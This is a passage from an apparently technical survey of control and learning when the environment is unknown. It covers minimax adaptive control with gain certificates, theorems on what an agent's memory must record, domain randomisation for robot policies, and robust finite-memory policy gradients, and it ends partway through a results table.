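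A nonlinear policy can do better, even without memory, because the size of the state can serve the same purpose. In this and all the examples below, a = 2 and b = ±1. The controller plays u = −2x if |x| is between 1 and 4, u = 2x if it is between 4 and 16, and so on, switching at each power of 4 (including powers below 1). A correct action takes the state to 0, while a wrong one multiplies it by 4 and so moves it into the next band, where the controller's action is correct.

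Under this policy, however, tiny disturbances can make the state grow forever. If b = −1 and x = 3.99, the next state is 15.96. A disturbance of 0.04 moves it to 16, where the controller makes the same mistake again and sends it to 64. A disturbance of −0.01 then moves it to 63.99, and the pattern repeats.

### Limiting the effect of disturbances

*Minimax adaptive control* rules out this kind of fragility by limiting how much the system amplifies disturbances. A policy has a *gain* of at most γ if, whenever the run starts at x = 0,

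Σ (qx² + ru²) ≤ γ² Σ w²

for every sequence of disturbances and every environment. The sums run over time, and the positive weights q and r set the relative cost of large states and large inputs. French and Megretski (2004), in *Open problems in adaptive control*, asked for which families of systems an efficient algorithm can find a single controller that meets such bounds, or prove that none exists.

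According to Rantzer (2004), in *l2 gain bounded adaptive control of a first order linear system*, no single policy has a bounded gain for all first-order linear systems, so some limit on the parameters is necessary. If the designer knows a bound on the unknown parameter, the gain of a standard adaptive controller grows at most in proportion to that bound.

*Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) considers a finite list of models (Aᵢ, Bᵢ), each of which is one environment. The adversary picks a model once and a disturbance at every step to maximise Σ (qx² + ru² − γ²w²), while the controller tries to minimise it. Large states increase this total, and each unit of squared disturbance reduces it by γ². If the controller can keep the total below a fixed multiple of the squared initial state, its gain is at most γ.

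### What the controller has to remember

If the state moves from x to x′ after input u, a model (A, B) can explain the move only with a disturbance of x′ − Ax − Bu. Over the whole run, the model needs a total squared disturbance of

Σ |x′ − Ax − Bu|².

Multiplying out the squares shows that this total depends on the data only through sums of products, such as Σ x′x, Σ x′u and Σ xu. Rantzer collects these sums in a matrix Z and proves that the controller can act optimally using only x and Z. In the scalar case, Z contains six different numbers, no matter how long the system runs.

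The proof lets the adversary choose each next state directly. At the end of the run, the adversary receives a penalty for the disturbances, calculated under whichever model makes that penalty smallest. The unknown parameters now affect only this final penalty, which the controller can calculate from Z, so the order of past events does not matter. Z replaces the history, as the counters and beliefs did in earlier cases. Its entries are real numbers, so a machine with finitely many internal states can only approximate it.

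### The controller and its certificate

Finding the exact optimum is intractable in most cases, according to *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023). Rantzer therefore proposes a simpler controller, which keeps one score per model and repeats three steps:

1. Add each model's latest squared prediction error to its score.
2. Find the model k with the lowest score.
3. Play u = −Kₖx, where Kₖ is a feedback gain designed for that model.

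To certify a gain of γ, the designer looks for numbers pᵢⱼ = pⱼᵢ between 0 and γ², one for each pair of models. In the scalar case, they must satisfy

pᵢₖ ≥ q + rKₖ² + m²/(1/pᵢⱼ − 1/γ²) − γ²d²

for all i, j and k. Here m is the average of the next states that models i and j predict from x = 1 under gain Kₖ, and d is half the difference between them. The first two terms are the cost of the current step, and the third bounds the later cost after the worst disturbance. The last term accounts for learning. When the models predict different next states, the adversary can't match both predictions, so keeping both models plausible costs it at least γ²d². With several state variables, the numbers pᵢⱼ become matrices, and the designer can search for them by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

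In the example, let q = 1, r = 0.01 and γ = 6.1, with a feedback gain of 2 for b = 1 and −2 for b = −1. The values p₁₁ = p₂₂ = 1.04 and p₁₂ = 18.2 satisfy every inequality:

| Case | m² | d² | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, right gain | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| One model, wrong gain | 16 | 0 | 18.2 | 18.16 |
| Both models | 4 | 4 | 1.04 or 18.2 | −5.3 |

Without the learning term, the right side in the last row would be 143.5, and the certificate would fail. The inequalities guarantee that

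Σ (x² + 0.01u²) ≤ 18.2x₀² + 37.21 Σ w²,

where x₀ is the initial state.

### A short run

Suppose b = −1, the run starts at x = 1, and the controller assumes b = 1 when the scores are equal.

| Step | State x | Score of b = 1 | Score of b = −1 | Input u | Disturbance w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 355.14 | 0.34 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
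| 3 | 0.2 | 357.10 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first input pushes the state the wrong way, but the controller can tell the sign from the size of the error. From then on, it cancels the state, so only the latest disturbance remains. The total cost over these four steps is 22.2, below the certificate's bound of 32.3.

The controller relies on the adversary being unable to change the sign. Suppose the sign switches to b = 1 just before the input at step 3 and there are no further disturbances. The old data still fit b = −1 much better, so the state grows to 0.8, 3.2, 12.8 and 51.2 before the controller changes its estimate of the sign. Rantzer observed a similar delay in a simulation of a double integrator (a system whose input sets its acceleration) after reversing the input's sign at step 10. The gain bound still holds in such cases if the effects of the switch count as disturbances, but these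 disturbances can be very large.

### The smallest possible gain

If the controller knew the sign and inputs were free, it could always cancel the state, which would give a gain of 1. When the sign is unknown, Rantzer shows that the smallest achievable gain is

|a| + √(1 + a²),

or 4.24 for a = 2. Vinnicombe had proved in 2004 that a controller can achieve this in the scalar case and conjectured that none can do better.

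The proof that no policy can do better uses an adversary that keeps both signs equally plausible. If this adversary can force a cost of tx² in a given number of steps, one extra step raises t to at least 1 + γ²a²/(γ² − t). Starting from t = 1, with γ = 4 and a = 2, the values are 1, 5.3, 7.0, 8.1, 9.1, 10.3, 12.1 and 17.6. The last exceeds γ² = 16, so with one more step the adversary can make the cost arbitrarily large. For the same a, the values converge if γ is at least 4.24. Rantzer extends the formula to some systems with several state variables, but acknowledges that two inequalities in the argument for the optimal policy need further elaboration.

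The optimal policy randomises when it has too little data. In the scalar case, it can toss a coin between u = −ax and u = ax. The coin starts fair and becomes more biased as evidence accumulates, until the controller can act deterministically. Without disturbances, a fair coin gives an expected squared next state of 8x² for either sign, compared with 16x² for a deterministic choice that turns out to be wrong. Playing u = 0 would give only 4x², but the controller would learn nothing about the sign.

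The inequality for finite lists is sufficient for a gain bound but not necessary. Rantzer (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition. It requires a convex cone of cost functions that solves an equation similar to the one for v in a known MDP. The controller again summarises the past in a sum of data. It may have to randomise, because the minimax theorem in the proof would otherwise not apply.

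*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the problem from an unknown sign to a continuous set of possible input vectors B, with A known and a single input. The example is an unstable system with two state variables and a gain bound of 10. In the simulation, the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises for one step, quickly learns B and acts deterministically from then on.

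### Noisy measurements

So far, the controller has measured the state exactly. If it has only a noisy measurement, it can't calculate the disturbance a model needs to explain the data, because part of any prediction error may come from the sensor. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) notes that real-valued sensor noise typically makes it impossible to summarise the history in finitely many numbers. It gives an exception for systems where each measurement leaves only finitely many possible states, as when a sensor measures the size of x but not its sign.

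A controller also doesn't need the full history when the adversary chooses from a finite list of linear models. *Learning-Enabled Robust Control with Noisy Measurements* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2022) gives a controller for scalar systems, and *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) extends the approach to several state variables. For each model, the controller keeps a running score and runs an *observer*, which estimates the current state assuming that model is true. These estimates and scores replace the full history, so the number of values to remember grows in proportion to the number of models. For systems with delays, the controller can keep its chosen feedback gain for several steps before it compares the scores again.

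### Gain bounds and reaching a target

A reachability specification requires the state to enter a target region at some time, while a gain bound limits the total cost over the whole run, and neither implies the other.

Suppose disturbances never exceed 0.1 and the target region is |x| ≤ 0.1. A memoryless controller that chooses between u = −2x and u = 2x by a fair coin toss at every step enters the region with probability 1/2 each time. It therefore reaches the target with probability 1, even if the adversary can change the sign before every toss. But each wrong guess multiplies the state by about 4. After a single disturbance, the expected squared state grows by a factor of 8 per step, so the controller has no finite gain.

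Conversely, a gain bound doesn't guarantee that the state reaches the target if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. The adversary can cancel every input by choosing w = −bu, so the state doubles at every step. The adaptive controller's scores then stay equal, and it never identifies the sign. This doesn't violate the gain bound, because the squared disturbance is four times the squared state at every step. Rantzer finds that the worst disturbance for the double integrator also makes the state grow exponentially, because the current state must stay large compared with past data to keep the controller uncertain.

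If the disturbances are limited, a gain bound does imply that the state reaches certain targets. If the sum of the squared disturbances is finite, so is the sum of the squared states, and the state converges to 0. If each disturbance is at most δ in size, the state enters any region |x| ≤ r with r > γδ. For δ = 0.1 and r = 0.7, the certificate implies that a run from x = 1 enters the region within 155 steps, although it doesn't guarantee that the state stays there. The adaptive controller actually reaches |x| ≤ 0.1 in at most two steps, because its first input either cancels the state or reveals the sign.

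This controller can recover from a wrong first input because the system can be brought back from any state. If the run failed whenever |x| exceeded 3, the same input could take the state from 1 to about 4 and end the run. A cautious controller could instead try u = −0.9, which leads to a state near 1.1 or 2.9, depending on the sign. With disturbances of at most 0.1, both outcomes are safe and reveal the sign, so the controller can cancel the state at the next step. From x = 1.6, no input is safe for both signs, because without a disturbance the next state is 3.2 + u for one sign and 3.2 − u for the other, and at least one of these is 3.2 or more.

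## What a competent agent's memory must record about its environment

The controllers described so far store what their designers chose, such as a knowledge set, a belief or a sum of past data, but a neural network trained by trial and error learns what to store. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what such an agent must remember to perform well.

Yamin and colleagues study a setting that resembles a MEMDP, except that the agent also receives a goal. The agent compresses its history into a memory state, which might be a counter, a belief or the activations of a network. It chooses its action based only on the memory state and the goal, so two histories that produce the same memory state give the same action probabilities for a given goal. Yamin and colleagues measure regret in discounted reward and assume that it is at most e in every environment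 and for every goal.

### Two environments that need different actions

The first theorem concerns two environments that share a *bottleneck*, a state that every policy with low enough regret for some goal occupies at a particular time t with probability at least r. The time may differ between the environments. Each environment has its own set of good actions at the bottleneck, and the two sets do not overlap. The *value gap* d is the least that an agent loses by taking an action outside its environment's set there, even if it acts optimally for that environment afterwards.

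The theorem compares the memory states with which the agent arrives at the bottleneck in the two environments. It uses *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Yamin and colleagues prove that

distance ≥ 1 − x₁ − x₂, where x = e/(r γᵗ d) with each environment's own arrival time t.

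For e = 0.05, r = 0.9, γ = 0.95, d = 0.5 and t = 5 in both environments, each x is about 0.144, so the distance is at least 0.71. If both environments were equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory could correctly identify the environment at least 85 per cent of the time.

At the bottleneck, a memoryless agent has only the current state to go on, which is the same in both environments, so the distance is 0 and the two terms must add up to at least 1. Its regret is therefore at least 0.17 in one of the environments. (This assumes that the limit on regret in the definition of the bottleneck is at least 0.17. If the limit is lower, the theorem shows only that the agent's regret exceeds the limit.)

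To prove the theorem, suppose the agent takes a bad action at the bottleneck with probability y. Replacing the bad actions with good ones, and acting optimally afterwards, would raise its return by at least r γᵗ d y. Its return is within e of the best possible, so y is at most e/(r γᵗ d), which is x. In environment 1, the agent therefore takes one of that environment's good actions with probability at least 1 − x₁. The same actions are bad in environment 2, so it takes them there with probability at most x₂. Only memory can cause this difference, so the memory distributions must be at least as far apart as the action probabilities.

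The argument also works without discounting if runs have a bounded length. In Raskin's six-state example, the bottleneck is v, and r, γ and d are all 1, so the distance is at least 1 − 2e. A memoryless policy therefore has a regret of at least 1/2, which is the regret of the coin toss. When the first move indicates the right environment only 90 per cent of the time, the best policy has a regret of 0.1, and the theorem requires a distance of at least 0.8. A controller that remembers the first move arrives at v remembering t with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, so its distance is exactly 0.8, which shows that the bound can't be improved in general.

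### How much memory this requires

A single bit of memory can give a distance of 1, so a large distance doesn't require a large memory. A clock is enough if the agent reaches the bottleneck at step 3 in one environment and step 5 in the other.

With more environments, the same reasoning gives a minimum number of memory states. Suppose k environments share a bottleneck and no two have a good action in common. In any one memory state, the probabilities of taking a good action for each environment add up to at most 1. With N memory states, the total probability over the k environments is therefore at most N, while low regret requires a total of at least k(1 − x). For ten environments and x = 0.144, the agent needs at least nine memory states.

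This minimum never exceeds the number of environments, but the game of van der Vegt and colleagues requires 2ⁿ internal states for 2n environments. The theorem gives a necessary condition and doesn't show how much memory is enough. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses sufficiency with a joint belief over hidden states and environments, and shows that a standard POMDP planning method still works with this belief when the number of steps is fixed.

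### Recovering transition probabilities from memory

An agent may treat two environments alike if the same actions are good in both, even though their transition probabilities differ. Low regret on its goals therefore doesn't guarantee that those probabilities can be inferred from its memory.

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem adds *probe goals*, which test predictions about a single step. The value of an action under such a goal is the expected value of some function of the next state, such as the probability that the next state is s′. Suppose the agent's memory lets it estimate every probe's value to within ε, for every action and after every history. If two histories leave the same memory, the agent makes the same estimate after both, so the true values differ by at most 2ε. A decoder can then pick one history for each memory state and report the transition probabilities that hold after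 it. With ε = 0.02 and a probe for each next state, every probability it reports is correct to within 0.04. The full theorem includes another error term for probes that only approximate the functions of interest.

This result depends mostly on its assumption, which requires the memory to support predictions about bad actions as well as good ones from the first step, when the agent may have no evidence about its environment. Suitable probes may not exist either, because the value of an action normally includes later rewards, which can differ between environments.

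Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows which tasks would reveal the probabilities. An agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. The best bet depends only on whether the event's probability is above 1/2, so it is the same for 0.6 and 0.9. Nayebi constructs two POMDPs in which the best bet on every such event is the same after a certain history, although the probabilities differ. The agent reveals more if it can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, because it should switch when the lottery's chance passes the event's probability. With K lotteries spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most

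2δ + 1/(4K²),

where δ is the agent's average regret as a fraction of the best achievable success probability. For ten lotteries, this gives a typical error of at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with δ = 0.01.

Nayebi also proves a counterpart to the first theorem that uses average regret and needs no bottleneck. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. However the agent bets, its success probabilities in the two cases add up to 1. They would add up to 1.8 if it remembered which history had occurred and bet optimally, so its average relative regret is 0.44. An agent with low average regret can confuse such histories only if the evaluation rarely tests the difference.

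### A gridworld experiment

Yamin and colleagues illustrate their theorems with ForkWorld, a maze of ten cells. The agent starts at one end of a four-cell corridor. At the other end, the maze forks into two three-cell arms, one going up and one going down. The actions "up" and "down" work as named in the normal environment and are reversed in the swapped one. The goal is the end of one of the arms. The agent sees its position and the goal, but not which environment it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for reaching the end of the other arm, and it loses 0.01 per move. A run lasts at most 50 moves.

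Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 runs each and repeated the training eight times. All six are versions of the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Some are recurrent, which means the network passes an internal state from one step to the next. They also trained a decoder to predict the next cell from each agent's internal activations and chosen action, and compared its errors at the fork with those from always predicting the most common next cell.

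| Agent | Success rate | Decoder error | Error of the fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees the last three positions and last two actions | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Memoryless, told the environment | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the environment | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

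A second test measured how well a simple classifier could identify the environment from an agent's activations at the fork. On the first arrival, its accuracy was 48 per cent, no better than chance, for all four agents that didn't know the environment. This is because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the environments. After an agent had entered an arm and returned, the accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent for the agents with memory and 50 per cent for the memoryless one.

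This is a clear sign that the agents with memory record what they have learned, but the first theorem doesn't apply to them. An agent that knows the environment loses little from a wrong move at the fork, since it can turn back. With the experiment's rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, even waiting there for one step loses only 0.02 in value. This is the value gap, so the theorem covers only agents with regret below about 0.0095. No agent can achieve this, because it has to guess on its first arrival, and even if it tosses a fair coin, it loses about 0.019 on average. The theorem also doesn't cover the later visits, where the memories do differ, because an agent that knew the environment would never return to the fork.

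Yamin and colleagues state that a memoryless agent can't succeed more than half the time. This is true of deterministic policies, which are what they evaluated, but not of randomised ones. Suppose the goal is the top end, and a memoryless agent follows these rules:

- At the fork, press "up" with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.2.
- In the cell just below the fork, always press "down".
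- In the upper arm, toss a fair coin between "up" and "down".

In the swapped environment, pressing "up" at the fork takes the agent to the cell below, and pressing "down" there takes it back, so it can try again. In the normal environment, the agent usually enters the upper arm immediately, but if it presses "down" first, it goes the wrong way permanently. Within the 50-move limit, it succeeds about 57 per cent of the time in the normal environment and 77 per cent in the swapped one. The agent's position partly replaces memory, as the size of the state did for the nonlinear controller of an unstable system.

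The trained memoryless agent did much worse than either figure, often staying at the fork or going back into the corridor. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, since the same observation calls for opposite actions in the two environments. Training also limited the other agents. The recurrent agent that was told which environment it was in succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so missing information can't explain all the failures of the recurrent agents that weren't told.

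### When no agent can have low regret

The first theorem assumes low regret, which is a more demanding condition than achieving the best possible worst-case value. In Raskin's two-action example, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the environments. At e = 1/2, the bound on the distance is 0, so the theorem does not require memory, and memory would not help in this example.

Suppose that the controller in that example can first inspect the system. An inspection reveals the environment but ends the run in failure with probability f. Inspecting first guarantees a success probability of 1 − f, so at f = 0.6 the coin toss is still better and memory doesn't help. At f = 0.1, inspecting is better, and the controller must remember what it found. The theorem doesn't prove that memory is needed here. For a controller that already knows the environment, inspecting is only 0.1 worse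 than the right action, so the value gap is 0.1 and the theorem covers only policies with regret below 0.05, but even the best policy has a regret of 0.1. As in ForkWorld, the controller has to give up some value to get information that an informed controller wouldn't need. The theorem is more useful when the evidence appears on a route that an informed controller would take anyway, as in Raskin's six-state example.

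If one action is good in every environment, the controller doesn't need to tell the environments apart, and the theorem doesn't require it to. But the theorem applies only to pairs of environments, so it doesn't cover every case where memory matters. Suppose there are three environments and three actions, and in each environment a different action is fatal while the other two succeed. Any two environments share a safe action, so the theorem requires no difference in memory, but no action is safe in all three. A memoryless controller can guarantee a success probability of at most 2/3, while a controller that remembers an earlier clue to the environment can always succeed.

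### Agents that know which environment they face

Whether a competent agent must contain a model of its environment is an older question. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that this function could be trivial, so the theorem does not prove that every good controller must be a model of the system, though people often interpret it that way.

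Richens and Everitt study an agent that knows how its environment has changed and makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment. They prove that, in almost all such problems, if the agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes, one can use its policy to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its reward.

The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must predict whether a machine is on, and the machine is normally on with unknown probability p. The agent learns that someone will switch the machine off with probability λ and otherwise leave it alone. The best prediction changes from "on" to "off" when (1 − λ)p falls below 1/2. If the agent changes its prediction at λ = 0.375, then p must be 0.8.

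This information lies in how the policy responds to different descriptions of the environment, and the agent can use it without any memory of a run. Richens and Everitt note that their theorem also covers an agent that achieves low regret without being told about the change, since such an agent could be given the description and ignore it. But the theorem doesn't show what that agent would have to remember. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential problems in which actions affect the environment.

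Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and fully observed and vary the goal instead. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it must take action a in state s a total of n times, and either reach s′ on at most k of those attempts or on more than k. Its first action commits it to one of the two. If the probability of reaching s′ is p, a good agent changes its choice when k is near np, so its choices reveal p. The error of the estimate is at most

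√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is now the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its largest shortfall as a fraction of the best success probability. For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Agents that care only about the next state needn't have a model at all, because an optimal policy for such goals can be the same whatever the transition probabilities are.

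In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that agents that carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions.

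In Richens and colleagues' setting, the environment never changes, so training can build a model of it into the policy before a run begins. During the run, the agent may have to count its attempts, but it doesn't have to learn which environment it is in. Yamin and colleagues' agent faces a different environment in each run and has to identify it from its own history.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to randomised agents and to agents that can't see the state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The proof uses goals that require almost no memory, even when the agent's observations are poor. After the first action, an optimal agent can move at random and ignore everything it observes. If every state is reachable from every other, it will eventually make the required attempts, and there is no penalty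 for delay. The agent has to know a transition probability to choose its first action, but afterwards it can achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead of hidden states, an agent for which all states looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

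## Neural policies trained across many environments, with and without memory

Engineers who train a robot in simulation rarely know its exact masses, friction and delays. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*. The simulator draws a new environment at random at the start of each training run, and the training algorithm looks for a policy that does well on average over these draws. The environment usually stays the same until the run ends, so a policy with memory can use what it has seen. The draws follow a known distribution, so the controller in this training problem has a prior over environments and faces no adversary.

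### Early experiments (2017 to 2021)

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator varied 95 parameters, such as the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction and the delay between actions. Most stayed fixed during a run, but the sensor noise and the delays changed at every step.

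All the policies were neural networks. A *feedforward* network computes its action from its current input alone, so it is memoryless if that input is the current state. Peng and colleagues also trained a feedforward network that received the last eight states and actions in addition to the current state, and a recurrent network that used long short-term memory (LSTM), a common design. During training, a second network used the true parameters to score the policy's actions, but the policy itself was never given them. The policies were not trained further on the real arm.

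| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Feedforward, with the last eight states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Feedforward, current state only | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Feedforward, current state only, no randomisation | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

In simulation, randomisation raised the memoryless policy's success rate by 32 percentage points, and memory added another 4 to 8. The memoryless policy could do well because it received the puck's position and velocity at every step. If the puck slid too far, the arm could push it back without an estimate of the friction.

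The recurrent policy's lead was larger on the real arm, but there were few trials, and a recurrent policy no better than the memoryless one would still lead by at least this much about one time in ten. The choice of training environments had a clearer effect. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay fixed during training, the recurrent policy's success rate on the real arm fell from 0.89 to 0.29, and when they trained it without simulated sensor noise, the rate fell to 0.25.

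*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a much larger experiment at OpenAI. The training method started with a single environment and widened the range of each parameter as the policy improved. The full test consisted of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 moves. In ten attempts on the real hand, the best policy completed all 43 moves twice and at least half of them six times. A policy trained on fixed, hand-chosen ranges never got halfway, but it had far less training. With equal training, the average number of successful moves rose only from 1.8 with fixed ranges to 3.8 with widening ranges.

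OpenAI's researchers interfered with the recurrent policy's memory in 10,000 simulated runs of up to 50 cube flips each, but they didn't train a memoryless policy for comparison. In an undisturbed run, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. It rarely dropped the cube after an erasure, because the hand was already holding it in a good position.

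In another test, the researchers left the policy's memory intact and drew new physical parameters mid-run. The policy slowed down again, but it was more likely to fail than after losing its memory. The researchers think this happened because it kept taking actions suited to the old parameters, as Rantzer's adaptive controller did after the sign changed.

The memory also contained information about the environment. A small network could predict from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger than average. Its accuracy was about chance level at the start and rose to over 80 per cent after a few seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that mass matters less for this task because the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately.

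An agent can face a hidden environment even when its observations contain all the information it needs. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, and it lost one point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the correct label, so an agent that could classify every picture correctly would need no memory. But an agent trained on a limited set of pictures will misclassify some new ones, and for these the correct label is effectively hidden.

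Suppose the agent thinks that three labels are possible for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If these probabilities are right, its options compare as follows:

| Rule | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | infinite (40 per cent of runs never end) |
| Best memoryless random mixture | 1.7 |
| Guess the likeliest first, then at random among all three | 1.2 |
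| Work down the list | 0.5 |

The standard training algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues tested produced the first rule, because a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for the training pictures. Versions that guessed at random after a first mistake, or worked down the list, did equally well in training and better on new pictures. As with the two stiff doors, randomising is enough to reach the target eventually, but memory shortens the time it takes.

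Ghosh and colleagues call the agent's true problem an *epistemic POMDP*. At the start of each run, an environment is drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, and the agent doesn't see which one. They prove that if the prior is correct, a policy's average return in this POMDP, taken over the possible environments, equals its expected return at test time. The result doesn't guarantee a minimum return in the worst environment.

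### Randomised training since 2025

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the aim of domain randomisation in the same way. The ideal policy has the highest average value over the distribution of environments, and it can depend on the whole history. A memoryless network may therefore fall short of this ideal.

More recent robotics work still finds that memory helps. *VIRAL* (2025) trains a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects using camera images. Recurrent policies and feedforward policies with a history consistently did better than a policy that used only a single step, and longer histories helped further. Some of this gain may come from inferring parts of the robot's state that a single image doesn't show, rather than from identifying the environment.

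Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, study linear systems, where they can calculate the effect of memory exactly. In their example, the next state is ax + u plus noise, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. As in the earlier example with an unknown input sign, no linear feedback u = kx stabilises the system for both values of a. But the policy

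u = −0.21 × (previous state)

stabilises both. Without noise, the state's growth factors are 0.85 and 0.25 if a = 1.1, and −0.85 and −0.25 if a = −1.1. The policy works because, without control, two steps multiply the state by a², which is the same for both signs. It remembers one earlier state but never identifies a. With a suitable coefficient, policies of this form work whenever a is between −2 and 2. When the input's sign is unknown, by contrast, a linear controller fails even with memory.

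To find such policies, Fujinami and colleagues start with a short memory and lengthen it during training. They prove that their method converges to the policy with the lowest average cost over a sample of systems if the systems are similar enough and training starts from a policy that stabilises them all at no more than eight times the lowest cost. They acknowledge that the similarity condition may exclude systems that a single controller could stabilise.

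Minimising average cost can sometimes enforce success in every sampled environment, because a policy that fails to stabilise one of the sampled systems has infinite cost there and therefore infinite average cost. Maximising average success probability doesn't enforce this, because failure in one environment lowers the average only in proportion to that environment's weight. The recurrent policy's success rate of 0.91 in Peng and colleagues' simulator could mean that it always fails in 9 per cent of environments and always succeeds in the rest. Random tests can also miss rare failures. If a policy always fails in 1 per cent of environments, a test of 100 randomly drawn environments has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

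### Training against the worst environment

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) train policies for the worst case instead of the average in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. "Hidden-model POMDP" is another name for a multi-environment POMDP, and a fixed adversary picks the active environment.

Their algorithm, *robust finite-memory policy gradient* (RFPG), trains a finite-state controller, which is simpler than a neural network. The controller has a fixed number of memory states and two tables of probabilities. For each memory state and observation, one table gives the probability of each action and the other the probability of each next memory state. Training therefore determines what the controller remembers as well as how it acts. RFPG repeats two steps:

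1. Find the environment in which the current controller does worst.
2. Adjust both tables in ten small steps that improve the controller in that environment.

Once the controller is fixed, each environment becomes a random process with no decisions left, so solving linear equations gives the controller's exact value in that environment. Doing this separately for every environment would take too long when there are many. RFPG therefore merges the transitions that different environments share, and a verification tool called PAYNT searches the merged model for the worst environment.

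Raskin's two-action example shows why the second step must be short. Suppose the controller plays a with probability 0.6. Its worst environment is the one where b is correct, so training lowers this probability. Once the probability falls below 1/2, the other environment becomes the worst and training raises the probability again. The controller therefore stays near the coin toss, which is the best policy. If it were trained fully for either environment, it would always play the same action and guarantee nothing. Because the guarantee can fall during training, RFPG keeps the best controller it has found.

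The controller may not be the best possible, but its worst-case value is exact for the environments on the list. This is a stronger guarantee than a success rate in random tests. The guarantee doesn't cover environments missing from the list or an adversary that switches environments during the run.

To test how well controllers handle unseen environments, Galesloot and colleagues drew ten environments at random from each list, trained on them for up to an hour, and then computed the worst-case value over the full list. They repeated this with ten different draws. They compared RFPG with two alternatives. The first trains a separate policy for each of the ten environments and keeps the one with the best worst-case value over the ten. The second trains one policy for the average of the ten. The table gives the results relative to RFPG trained on the full list, which scores 1. For each alternative,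 it shows the result from the better of two training algorithms.

| Problem | Environments | Trained for one environment | Trained for the average of ten | RFPG trained on ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two hidden obstacles | 81 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoiding patrols | 1,600 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Mars rover | about 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
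| Grid with five hidden obstacles | about 12,000 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

RFPG beats training for the average by a wide margin only in power management, where the controller has to serve requests before a battery runs out. On the two obstacle grids and the rover problem, its lead is 0.05 or less, and on network scheduling it is slightly behind. The patrol results have standard errors of about 0.4, so they are weak evidence of which method is better. On the three largest problems, training on the full list of environments gave better results than training on ten.

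One run on the grid with five obstacles shows the trade-off between the two aims. The scores are negative because the controller is penalized for hitting an obstacle.

| Controller | Average over the ten | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
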